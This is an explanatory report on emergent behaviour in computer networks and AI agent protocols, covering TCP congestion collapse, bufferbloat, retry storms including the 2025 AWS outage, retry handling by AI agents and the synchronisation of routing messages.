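# Emergent behaviour in networks of AI agents and the protocols they run on

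## What protocols, layers and emergence are

A protocol is a shared set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages between machines. Web browsers, mail servers, routers and stock-exchange computers all use protocols, and since late 2024 programs built on large language models have had their own. Protocol designers mostly specify what two machines should do, such as which one sends first, what a valid reply looks like and how long to wait for it. When millions of machines follow these rules at once, the network can behave in ways that nobody specified. It can stay fully busy while delivering almost nothing, or machines with separate clocks can start acting at the same instant. Engineers call such behaviour emergent, though they disagree about how much the word explains.

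### A web request, down and up the layers

Network designers divide the work of communication into layers. A layer is a level of a protocol design that uses the services of the level below and hides its own workings from the level above. The number of layers varies between models. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989), the official standard for computers attached to the Internet, covers the link, IP and transport layers and leaves applications to a companion document. *Internet Network Layer Model*, a Dalhousie University course handout, has five layers: physical, data link, network, transport and application.

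Suppose someone opens a web page of train times. The browser, working at the application layer, writes a short request following the rules of HTTP, the web's protocol. The request contains the word GET, the path of the page and the name of the site. The browser passes it to the transport layer, usually TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which numbers the bytes and adds a header identifying the sending and receiving programs. TCP keeps a copy until the other side acknowledges receipt, and resends the data if no acknowledgement comes. The network layer, IP (Internet Protocol), adds another header with the addresses of the two computers. The link layer, such as Wi-Fi, then wraps the result in a frame addressed only to the next machine along the way, with a trailer for detecting damage. The physical layer turns the bits into radio signals. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer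 System Design*, draw the result as a nested structure, with the data in the middle and each layer's header and trailer inside the next layer's.

A router on the way removes only the frame. It reads the IP address, picks an outgoing link and builds a new frame to suit that link, which may be glass fibre. In the basic design it doesn't need to read any further. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, an end host needs every layer because the bits must reach the application, while a machine inside the network only has to pass the packet to the next hop. At the web server, each layer removes its own header and passes the rest upward, until the server program has the text that the browser wrote. The page of train times comes back the same way.

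Each layer hides details from the layer above it. The link layer hides the medium, so IP works the same way over radio and fibre. IP hides the route. TCP hides loss and disorder, so the browser receives one unbroken stream of bytes even if half the packets had to be resent. This separation allowed Wi-Fi to arrive in the late 1990s without changes to the web. But layering adds extra bytes, and it can hide information that a layer needs. When an acknowledgement fails to arrive, TCP in its basic form cannot tell whether a packet was damaged or was dropped from a full queue three networks away, even though the right response to one is wrong for the other.

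### AI agents, MCP and A2A

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, using either fixed rules or a model. The term predates the current interest in AI and includes heating controllers and share-trading programs. In an AI agent, a large language model that can call tools and send messages chooses the actions. A controlling program runs the model in a loop, starting by giving it the task and a description of the available tools. When the model outputs a tool request, the controlling program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

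The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how AI agents connect to tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024, when connecting an AI application to a database or calendar nearly always required custom code. Under MCP, the tool's owner runs a server and the AI application runs a client. If an agent has to find a train, the client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. If the model selects a tool named `find_trains`, the client sends a `tools/call` request with that name and the arguments Leeds, York and Friday. The server then searches its database and returns the departures as a few lines of text. The agent has no direct access to the database, and the server need not receive the rest of the agent's conversation.

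Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. Each agent publishes a card, a small file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. A company's purchasing agent might read the card of a furniture supplier's agent and send it a message asking for a quote on 200 chairs. The supplier's agent answers with a task number and a status, such as "working". It may ask about the colour. It then marks the task complete and attaches the quote. The purchasing agent does not learn which model, instructions or tools produced the price.

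The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, now hosts both protocols. Google handed over A2A in June 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation set up by Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Maintainers and steering committees, drawn largely from technology companies, decide on technical changes.

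Messages to remote MCP servers and A2A agents normally travel over HTTP, so a tool call passes through the same layers as the page of train times. Like the older protocols, the two specifications mostly describe an exchange between two parties. They do not determine how many agents will try to book a seat on the same train, or what those agents will do when they read the same list of departures in the same second.

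### What counts as emergent

*Types and Forms of Emergence*, Jochen Fromm's 2005 paper on systems of many agents, adopts the loosest definition in use, which comes from textbooks on complex systems. Under this definition, a property of a system is emergent if none of the system's basic elements has it. A clock's ability to show the time is therefore emergent, since no gear can do it. Philosophers often use stricter definitions. David Chalmers, whom Fromm cites, calls a property strongly emergent only if nobody could deduce it from the lower-level laws, even in principle. Mark Bedau's weak emergence suits networks better. A weakly emergent property can be derived from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulating them.

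Fromm's own contribution was to sort the cases by feedback, which occurs when an effect of the agents' actions becomes an input to their later actions.

| Type | Feedback | Predictability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | None from the whole to the parts | Predictable | A clock, a computer program doing its job |
| II, weak | From the whole to the parts, either damping (IIa) or amplifying (IIb) | In principle, though not in every detail | Ant trails and market prices (IIa), fads and bubbles (IIb) |
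| III, multiple | Several loops, damping and amplifying together | Chaotic or unpredictable | Stock markets, ecosystems |
| IV, strong | All of these, and between different systems | Unpredictable even in principle | Life, culture |

The taxonomy draws attention to whether feedback is positive or negative, which an engineer can often find out and sometimes change. It is less good at assigning each system a single type, because the type one sees depends on how long one watches. Fromm lists stock-market bubbles and crashes under type IIb but puts real stock markets under type III, because rising prices attract imitators for a while and later deter buyers.

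Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) applied Fromm's types to AI agents in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. They set type IV aside because they found no example among systems of agents, and they treated the unstable form of type II as a likely source of large-scale harm. Their example is language models that learn from text on the web. The quality of the web can hold steady if people correct the models' errors before the next round of training, but errors compound if crawlers collect the text unchecked. The models are the same in both cases, and only the feedback loop differs. The study relies on scenarios like this one rather than on experimental measurements.

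Software engineers came to the subject through failures. In 2006 Jeffrey Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, argued that as software grew larger, more connected and more spread out, unwanted emergent behaviour would become more common, and that engineers needed methods for foreseeing and diagnosing it. The definition he used calls behaviour emergent if no analysis of anything simpler than the whole system could have predicted it. His list of forms includes:

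- thrashing, where a system spends its effort on switching between jobs and hardly gets any of them done;
- unwanted synchronisation, where parts that should act at unrelated times act together;
- unwanted oscillation, where the system swings back and forth without settling;
- deadlock, where each part waits for another and everything stops;
- livelock, where the parts keep reacting to one another but none makes progress;
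- phase change, where a small increase in load or size tips the whole into a different state.

Mogul's examples ranged from computer networks to London's Millennium Footbridge. The bridge's engineers understood footbridges and crowds, but they had no figures for how walkers' responses to the sway would add to it.

Some students who reviewed Mogul's paper for a course at Brown University doubted that the category was necessary. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, objected that ants and drivers act without any view of the whole, whereas the author of a program generally has one, so an architect who fails to predict what the program does has simply built a buggy system. In the same set of reviews, James Tavares added that the definition would keep changing, since programmers learn to avoid the problems that surprised the previous generation.

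John Rushby, a specialist in safety-critical software at SRI International, had a similar doubt and took it further. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, slides for a talk he was giving by 2013, he asked whether such failures are "emergent or just unexpected" and answered that they are probably just unexpected. In his view, emergence is relative to a theory. Traffic jams look emergent until someone adds a rule to the model that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake, and then they follow from the model. He traced the failures to ignorance and described two kinds that can defeat even a carefully verified system. Engineers may never have thought of the requirement that the system violates, or they may have missed an interaction. For example, they can prove that components A and B running together (A‖B) have property P and that A‖C has property Q, and still find that A‖B‖C lacks P, because something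 C does, such as failing, disturbs the exchange between A and B. Rushby said this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

Even so, Gomez allowed that it may help to treat these failures as different in kind in complicated settings. The case for doing so is stronger on an open network than in the programs the students had in mind, because his objection depends on an architect who can see the whole system. The Internet has no such architect, and neither does a market in which the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent belong to different firms.

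*Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, gives a definition of emergence that doesn't depend on an observer's surprise. It counts a phenomenon as emergent if explaining it takes concepts that don't apply to the parts in isolation. Deadlock is one of its examples. In a seat-reservation system, one kind of process locks the payment record and then the seat record, while another kind locks them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of one kind can run together forever. If the two kinds run together, eventually one process holds the payment record while another holds the seat record, and each waits forever for the other. Computer scientists have had a full explanation of deadlock since about 1970, but it still counts as emergent under this definition because "halting for ever" has no meaning for a process on its own.

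### A test in three parts

In networks of machines, a property can be called emergent if it belongs to the whole system, is absent from the specification (so no part was designed to produce it), and disappears when the parts run in isolation. All three conditions can be checked with the design documents and an experiment, without judging how much the property should have surprised the engineers.

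Deadlock passes this test, but a crash that a programmer can reproduce on one disconnected machine does not, however puzzling it is. The test is also narrower than the definitions of Fromm and of Kopetz and colleagues, who count some intended results as emergent. One example from Kopetz and colleagues is a group of computers that keep a common time by exchanging clock readings, so that they still have it if any one clock fails. Only the group can do this, but the designers intended it, so this report counts it as ordinary engineering.

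The isolation condition matters a good deal with AI agents. If a hundred copies of one model pick the same train when each runs alone, their agreement may overload the train, but interaction did not produce the agreement. Applying the condition can take care. A bidder without rivals is hardly taking part in an auction, so the closest substitute for isolation may be to give it a recording of old bids, which its actions cannot affect. In Rushby's three-component case, A and B work properly as a pair, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the failure.

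A fault in Autonet, an experimental local network at the Digital Equipment Corporation, shows how such a property can form across layers. LibreTexts' *War Stories*, a textbook chapter on surprises in protocol design, describes it. The machines formed a tree. A message for everyone went up to the root, which sent it back down every branch. Machines accepted only messages travelling downward, so each got one copy. Occasionally, the network collapsed under a storm of repeated messages. Analysis of the software didn't reveal the cause, but a hardware expert eventually found it. Someone would unplug a computer and leave the cable dangling, and an open-ended cable of that type reflects signals almost perfectly. The echo of a downward message looked like a new message on its way up, so the next machine forwarded it to the root, which sent it out again, and this repeated as fast as the network could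 carry it. The storm needed both the cable and the broadcast scheme, because the echo would otherwise have died away and each machine would have received one copy. Programmers couldn't see the cause in the software because the layering that let them ignore cables also hid the cables' effects.

### Feedback, delay and coupling

A phantom traffic jam, which forms without an accident or roadworks, shows step by step how emergence happens. On a busy motorway, one driver touches the brake. The driver behind notices perhaps a second later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to brake a little harder. The next driver brakes harder still. Dozens of cars back, someone comes to a stop. The patch of stationary traffic then moves slowly backwards along the road, while each car in it eventually drives out at the front.

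Coupling is any channel, intended or not, through which one agent's action changes another's. Cars are coupled through their brake lights, which are an intended channel, and also through road space, because a car that slows leaves less room for the car behind whether or not its driver means to signal anything. Kopetz and colleagues use the term hidden channels for indirect links that the sender is unaware of and that the designers left out of their models. Autonet's dangling cable fits this definition.

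The jam involves feedback because braking drivers create it and it makes the next drivers brake. How bad it gets depends on delay. Each driver is trying to restore a safe gap, which is a damping response, but reacts to a situation that is already a second old and so overcorrects. With quicker reactions or longer gaps, the same habits would smooth out the disturbance. Kopetz and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Parunak and VanderBok and by Huberman and Hogg, which found that variable delays play a key part in emergent misbehaviour. Darius and colleagues describe feedback as necessary for emergence but not sufficient, and traffic on most motorways keeps moving even when some drivers brake.

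A traffic jam can also last long after the braking that caused it. Computer networks can fail in a similar way, when a brief overload leaves the system stuck even after the load returns to normal. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) treats these failures as an emergent property, sustained by feedback loops among components that are each working correctly.

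## How resending lost messages brought the Internet to a near halt in 1986

The Internet got stuck in this way in October 1986. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley are about 400 yards apart, and data between them crossed only three of the network's switches. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that throughput between the two sites dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40, in the first of a series of such failures. *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a short history from ESnet, the research network now based at the laboratory, puts the low point at 320 bits per second and says that mail that used to arrive in minutes took a whole day. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, the number of bits in a byte, so one of them may come from confusing the two units. By either figure, the connection lost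 at least 99% of its throughput.

Van Jacobson headed the laboratory's network research group. He and Mike Karels, who worked on the university's version of the Unix operating system, suspected that the system's TCP software was misbehaving, and they found that it was.

### How the loop works

Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, had already described the mechanism and named it congestion collapse. This is a lasting state in which a network is fully busy but delivers almost no useful work. Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network had heavily loaded long-distance links. It therefore ran into trouble that ARPANET, the research network at the core of the early Internet, mostly escaped because it had capacity to spare. The collapse develops in steps:

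1. A large file transfer starts, and packets reach a gateway (now usually called a router) faster than its outgoing link can carry them. They wait in a queue.
2. The wait delays the acknowledgements. Round trips lengthen faster than the senders update their estimates of them.
3. The senders' timers run out. Each sender treats its packet as lost, although the packet is still in the queue, and sends another copy.
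4. The copies join the queue and lengthen the wait, which sets off more timers.
5. The gateway runs out of memory and drops packets, which the senders then really do have to resend.

All of these steps can happen without a broken part. On an uncrowded network, the same timer resends only packets that have gone missing, and no specification calls for filling a queue with copies, so the collapse meets the three-part test for emergence. The collapse is also stable, since it persisted when Nagle's team deliberately caused it on Ford's network.

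*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on failures in data centres, describes a server that can handle about 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. The same numbers can describe a network link carrying packets. Suppose a burst of extra traffic leaves 600 packets in the queue, so that each new packet waits two seconds. Without resending, the link's spare capacity of 20 packets a second would clear the backlog in 30 seconds. But if the senders' timers run out after one second and they send one more copy of each packet, 560 packets arrive every second, 260 more than the link can carry. The queue keeps growing even though the burst is over and the senders have only their usual 280 new packets a second to deliver.

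Cutting the traffic a little doesn't help. At 160 new packets a second, the copies bring the total to 320, which is still too many. The queue starts to shrink only when new traffic falls below 150 packets a second, about half of what the link carried comfortably before the burst. If the senders start sending four copies of every packet, new traffic has to fall below 75.

### The repair by Jacobson and Karels

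According to ESnet, the two men spent six months asking why the Internet was failing before they asked how it had ever worked. Their answer was a principle that Jacobson called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily, it should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. A sender can follow this rule without measuring the network, because the receiver cannot acknowledge packets faster than the slowest link delivers them. A sender that releases one packet per acknowledgement therefore keeps to that link's pace.

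A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it. The old software began by sending a whole window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. A computer on a 10-megabit local network could therefore send eight packets in a row to the gateway to a 56-kilobit line, at about 200 times the rate the line could carry. Jacobson and Karels replaced this with slow start. The sender begins with a window of one packet and adds one for each acknowledgement, so the window doubles every round trip and reaches 32 packets after five. In a test over a 230-kilobit link, a single connection with the old software used 35% of the bandwidth available to it, resent almost everything at least once and sent some data five times. With slow start, the connection resent nothing and ran at the full rate after two seconds.

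The next fault was in the timer. The TCP standard suggested waiting for twice the average round-trip time before resending. But delays become more variable as well as longer when a network fills up, and at 75% of capacity Jacobson expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen. By his estimate, doubling the average copes with loads of up to 30%. Above that level, senders resend packets that are merely late, just when the network has least room for them. His timer therefore tracks two quantities, the average round-trip time A and the typical deviation from it, D. Each new measurement M updates both:

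```
error   = M − A
A       = A + error / 8
D       = D + (|error| − D) / 4
timeout = A + 2D
```

When delays on a path average 200 milliseconds, the old rule waits 400 milliseconds before resending. If delays typically stray from the average by 10 milliseconds, the new timer waits 220, so the sender detects a real loss much sooner. If they stray by 150, the timer waits 500, and a packet that takes 450 milliseconds no longer triggers a needless copy. When a resent packet also goes unacknowledged, the sender waits longer after each failure, usually doubling the wait, which is called exponential back-off. Jacobson wrote that no other scheme would work, though he supported this with an analogy to linear systems and left out the proof.

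With a reliable timer, a timeout probably means that a packet was lost. TCP still cannot tell whether the cause was damage or a full queue, but Jacobson put losses from damage at under 1% on most paths, so he treated every loss as a sign of congestion. After a loss, the sender halves its target window, restarts from one packet, and uses slow start to climb back to the new target. It then adds only one packet per round trip. Engineers call this additive increase with multiplicative decrease. The sender has to cut steeply because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and it has to increase slowly because a network is easy to overfill and takes a long time to drain. Jacobson gave no justification for the increase rule, called one of his reasons for halving "handwaving", and thought that one packet per round trip was almost certainly too large a step.

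He then tested the new rules with four one-megabyte transfers from LBL to Berkeley, started three seconds apart over a shared link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Without the new rules, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were resends. One connection got 8 kilobytes a second, two got 5 each and one got 0.5, while about 6 kilobytes a second was wasted. With the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were resends and the four connections together used the whole link.

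The fix required no change to the machines inside the network. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, an article in the networking newsletter Systems Approach, argues that the fix spread quickly partly because of this, and partly because few operating systems were in use and few people maintained them.

### How two senders reach nearly equal shares

Additive increase with multiplicative decrease also moves competing senders towards equal shares, even though no central controller assigns them. Chiu and Jain (1989) proved this in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* for a simple model in which users of one link learn only whether it is overloaded.

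Suppose a link can hold 100 packets per round trip, and sender A has a window of 20 while sender B has 80. The link is full, so both lose a packet and halve their windows, to 10 and 40. Each then adds one packet per round trip. After 25 round trips they have 35 and 65, and the link is full again.

| Moment | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Both halve | 10 | 40 | 30 |
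| Link full again | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Both halve | 17.5 | 32.5 | 15 |
| Link full again | 42.5 | 57.5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 21.25 | 28.75 | 7.5 |
| Link full again | 46.25 | 53.75 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both windows leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both windows halves it, so after n halvings the gap of 60 has shrunk to 60/2ⁿ. Other plausible rules would not make the windows equal. If the senders responded to a loss by subtracting a fixed number of packets, the gap would stay at 60. If they increased their windows by a fixed percentage, B's window would always be four times the size of A's.

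The proof assumes that all users receive the same signal and react to it together. On a real link, B may lose a packet while A loses none, and Chiu and Jain could not guarantee convergence where delays differ greatly. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) reported that later theory and experiments both show that TCP does not settle at exactly fair shares. Shares were also uneven in Jacobson's test, where two connections got 8 kilobytes a second and the other two got 4.5. The receivers of the slower pair held back their acknowledgements, which made the senders transmit in bursts and lose more packets. Even so, the slowest connection did nine times better than the slowest one under the old software.

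### Bufferbloat

TCP's new rules relied on congestion causing packet losses promptly. A sender keeps enlarging its window until a queue overflows, so a larger queue makes everyone's packets wait longer. Nagle had warned in 1984 that adding memory to gateways would only delay a collapse and make it worse, since a longer queue has room for more duplicates. But gateways with too little memory caused heavy losses, and engineers came to recommend generous buffers. According to Systems Approach, router designers spent years following a sizing rule that held only for links with very few connections. Nichols and Jacobson (2012), in *Controlling Queue Delay*, also blamed cheap memory and a "more is better" mentality for oversized buffers.

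The result was bufferbloat, in which large, permanently full buffers cause long delays. *Bufferbloat*, by Gettys and Nichols, describes how Jim Gettys found the problem at home, where his children complained that the Internet was slow. While he was copying 20 gigabytes to a computer at MIT, the round-trip time rose from under 10 milliseconds to more than 1.2 seconds. The fault had been hard to find because he usually stopped the copying to investigate, and the delay then vanished. His uplink carried 2 megabits a second, so a 10-millisecond path needed only about 2.5 kilobytes in transit to stay busy (2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 bits), but he found 500 kilobytes.

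Gettys was still getting all the bandwidth he paid for. Bufferbloat differs from the collapse of 1986 in that data arrive at the full rate, but very late. The delay matters little for a file transfer, but it disrupts phone calls and web browsing. It also slows TCP's response to congestion, because the sender can't detect a dropped packet until the rest of the queue has drained. According to Gettys and Nichols, a buffer ten times too large multiplies the delay by ten and makes TCP react a hundred times more slowly.

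Other homes had the same problem. A 2007 study of nearly 2,000 home connections, which Gettys and Nichols cite, found that upstream queues often held more than 600 milliseconds of data on telephone lines and generally more than a second on cable. A 2010 study of 130,000 test sessions found severe overbuffering in every kind of broadband. No fixed buffer size works everywhere, because a 128-kilobyte buffer takes a third of a second to empty at 3 megabits a second and a full second at 1 megabit. The remedy is active queue management, in which a router drops or marks a few packets early so that senders slow down before the buffer fills. Jacobson and Sally Floyd published such a scheme in 1993, but when Gettys and Nichols wrote, many devices still lacked one and many operators had not switched theirs on.

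### Retries that multiply

Programs that run over TCP have their own timers. If a server takes too long to answer, the program sends its whole request again. TCP delivers the second request as reliably as the first, because nothing at the transport layer distinguishes a retry from new work.

Retries multiply when several programs in a chain behave like this. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large services, describes a web page that calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. Suppose the database is overloaded and returns errors. If the page, the front end and the back end each make up to four attempts per request, a modest number for any one program, a single click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

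Even one layer of retries can turn a slight overload into a serious one. In another of Google's examples, a server can accept 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail. A second after that, 300 fail. If the servers start crashing under the load, a return to normal traffic won't be enough for the service to recover. When only a tenth are healthy at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second first.

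*The Ghost in the Datacenter* summarises an earlier study of 22 lasting failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Spotify. Retries were the most common reason the failures persisted, and played a part in more than half of them. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a server's useful output stays near zero. The server may be running at full capacity, but it spends its time on requests whose senders have already stopped waiting.

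The engineering advice on retries goes back to 1988. Google recommends exponential back-off with jitter, a random addition to each wait that keeps clients from retrying at the same time. It also recommends limiting the attempts per request and giving each server process a retry budget, for instance 60 retries a minute, beyond which the process does not retry failed requests. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, the limit per request is not enough by itself, because the server can get stuck even with a finite number of retries. The paper's preferred solution is to put first attempts and retries in separate queues and serve first attempts first, which can prevent the failure without making clients wait longer.

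### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Thirty-nine years after the collapse at Berkeley, the same loop disabled part of Amazon Web Services, the world's largest cloud provider. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure at its Northern Virginia site that lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 pm the next day.

The outage began with a fault in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, rather than congestion. Automatic programs keep DynamoDB's network addresses up to date. One of them was running unusually late and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, and customers could reach the database again within 15 minutes.

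But customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. A system called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each of Amazon's physical servers and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired during the night. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and it then queued more. AWS describes this state as "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

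Because of the backlog, new virtual machines started before their network settings had reached them, so they alternately failed and passed health checks. The automatic systems kept removing working capacity and putting it back, which overloaded the health checker. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal. AWS later promised, among other changes, to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove and to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. The queue limit is close to what Nagle's gateways did when they told senders to slow down before memory ran out.

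### Guidance on retries by AI agents

AI agents add more layers that can retry a failed request. When a tool call fails, the model may repeat it, the controlling program may repeat it automatically, and the tool's server may be retrying its own database at the same time. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* advises developers to sort failures first, because a rate limit or a brief outage justifies another attempt, while a wrong password will fail every time. For the first kind, it recommends exponential back-off with jitter and two retry budgets, one for each run of an agent and one shared by all runs. Without the shared budget, a thousand agents with three retries each could send 3,000 extra requests to a service that is already failing. Cloudflare's *Retries*, the documentation for a toolkit used to build agents, lists a default of three attempts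 with jittered back-off, but the toolkit retries every kind of error unless the developer supplies a rule.

Actual agent code often lacks such limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 confirmed defects that could trap an agent in an endless loop. In 47 of them, the code set no limit on retries, tool calls or turns in a conversation between agents. One program kept asking a model for a plan until it received a reply in the right format, however many requests that took. Researchers found these defects by analysing code, and an endless loop in one agent is less serious than a network-wide collapse. But such a loop keeps sending requests for as long as the service is failing, so it can sustain an overload that something else started.

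Limits in the controlling program are more useful because a model's decisions about retrying can depend on wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what models do when a tool call times out and the agent cannot tell whether the action went through. A safe retry reuses the original request's idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The test also included a second, useless key. When this was described as an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was called a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. In a separate test, however, moving the retry option to the top of the list lowered the retry rates of Terra and the older GPT-5.4 by 17 to 27 percentage points. TCP's timer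 is not affected by such changes because it responds only to measured delays.

It is safer to check whether the first attempt worked before making a second. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this check significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested, although the tests used a simulator and only two kinds of task.

The servers that run the models can also get stuck. When a call times out, the server may still be working on it when the retry arrives, and it then starts the same work again. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) put a burst of load on servers running three open models and measured what happened to later calls. With retries on, the servers delivered none of those calls if they did not cancel timed-out work, and between 13% and 38% if they did.

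Most discussion of AI agents causing retry storms in the wider world still consists of warnings. ACM's *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* (2026), the notice for a talk, argues that autonomous agents increase the danger but names no outage that they caused. Avaya, which sells customer-service systems, imagines a delivery delay in *The Customer Agent Stampede* during which 10,000 personal agents each check an order six times in an hour. That would produce 60,000 requests on behalf of 10,000 customers. Avaya presents this as a planning scenario and acknowledges that its evidence does not establish how often such surges happen today.

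## Routers that fell into step and routes that swung back and forth

Jitter separates clients that all failed at the same moment, but machines can also fall into step when they start at different times. In May 1992, two researchers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory were measuring packet loss by sending runs of a thousand pings, about one a second. A ping is a short test message that the receiving computer echoes back. Floyd and Jacobson (1994) report in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* that every run to Harvard or MIT lost at least 3% of its pings, whatever the time of day. In a run from Berkeley to MIT, the losses came every 90 seconds.

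The packets were disappearing at the core routers of NEARnet, New England's academic network. Every 90 seconds, these routers sent one another routing messages, which describe the available routes. They couldn't forward other packets while processing a large routing message. New software fixed the problem. Some engineers suspected that the routers were also sending their messages at the same time, but Floyd and Jacobson knew of no direct evidence for this.

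They had seen synchronisation itself in 1988, on their laboratory's network. Each router ran DECnet, the Digital Equipment Corporation's set of protocols, and sent a routing message every 120 seconds. Within hours of coming back up after a failure, all the routers were sending their messages at the same time.

### How resetting a timer pulls routers together

Floyd and Jacobson built a model of such a network with four main quantities:

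- N is the number of routers, 20 in the main simulations.
- Tp is the average wait that a router sets on its timer, 121 seconds.
- Tc is the time a router needs to send its own message or process someone else's, 0.11 seconds.
- Tr is the largest random variation in the wait, at first 0.1 seconds. Each wait falls anywhere between Tp − Tr and Tp + Tr with equal probability.

A router resets its timer only after it has sent its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. Suppose router A's timer runs out at noon. On its own, A would reset it 0.11 seconds later. But router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after noon, so A also has to process B's message and finishes 0.22 seconds after noon. B started processing A's message at noon and then has to send its own, so it finishes at the same time as A. The two routers therefore reset their timers together, and they stay in step until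 random variation makes one timer run out more than 0.11 seconds before the other.

The pair now spends 0.22 seconds on messages in each round, while a lone router spends 0.11. It therefore sends a little later each time, relative to the others, and eventually runs into the next router. Larger clusters drift faster because they have more messages to process. They also lose members less often, since a router usually escapes only if its timer runs out well before all the others. For a cluster of i routers, the model gives these chances per round:

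```
drift             d = (i − 1) × (Tc − Tr/(i + 1))
losing a member     = (1 − Tc/(2Tr))^i
gaining a member    = 1 − exp(−(N − i + 1) × d/Tp)
```

With the values above, the formulas give:

| Routers in cluster | Chance of losing one | Chance of gaining one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 7.9% |

Clusters of up to four routers are more likely to shrink than to grow, while larger ones are more likely to grow. Small clusters can form and break up for a long time before one happens to get large enough to absorb the rest. In one simulation, 20 routers that started at random times were all sending together after about a day. In another with the same settings but different random numbers, clusters of up to five formed and broke up, and the routers were still out of step when the run ended.

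The formulas are approximate. They assume that the largest cluster gains or loses at most one router per round, and they overestimate the times seen in the simulations by a factor of two or three. Floyd and Jacobson also chose the value of Tc without measuring a real network. But they cite preliminary experiments by Win Treese at MIT, in which real computers on a local network synchronised under a similar algorithm.

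### One more router, and how much randomness to add

As routers are added, the model network changes abruptly from almost never synchronised to almost always synchronised. The change comes at about nine routers when Tr is 0.11 seconds, and at about 22 when Tr is 0.3 seconds. An extra router shortens the gap a cluster must cross to reach its next member, and it makes the full cluster harder to break. Floyd and Jacobson say their analysis explains the abrupt change but doesn't predict exactly where it falls on a real network. Even so, an engineer who tests a few routers and finds nothing wrong can't assume that a larger network will behave the same way.

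Preventing synchronisation takes more randomness than one might expect. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, routers took about 0.3 seconds to process a routing message, and Floyd and Jacobson calculated that they would need at least a second of random variation. As a general guide, they found that clusters break up quickly when the random variation (Tr) is ten times the processing time (Tc). By the formula, a full cluster of 20 loses a member about once in nine million rounds with the original Tr of 0.1 seconds, but at ten times Tc the chance is 36% in every round. Their simplest recommendation was to choose each wait at random from between half and one and a half times the normal period, so a 30-second timer would wait between 15 and 45 seconds.

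The 1988 specification for RIP, a routing protocol with a 30-second timer, already warned that routers tend to synchronise when their processing load affects the timer. The specification, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *3.3. Timers*, allowed two remedies, either a small random addition to each wait or a clock unaffected by the processing load, but did not specify how large the addition should be. With the independent clock, routers that restart together after a power cut stay synchronised, whereas random waits separate them. *RIP Timers*, documentation from the router maker Juniper Networks, describes a small random addition to the 30 seconds.

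Routers in the model synchronise only if their periods are nearly the same, messages from other routers can delay their timers, and there is too little randomness to break the synchronisation. Some network layouts violate the first condition. If four routers connect only to a central fifth, the central one processes four incoming messages per round and each of the others processes one, so its period is longer than theirs and they soon drift apart. A ring, in which every router has two neighbours, is more likely to stay synchronised.

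The behaviour also meets the test for emergence, since a router running alone sends a message about every two minutes. Some synchronised traffic does not meet it, such as the hourly peaks Floyd and Jacobson mention, when people fetched the latest weather map from Colorado. Each person would have fetched the map on the hour without the others.
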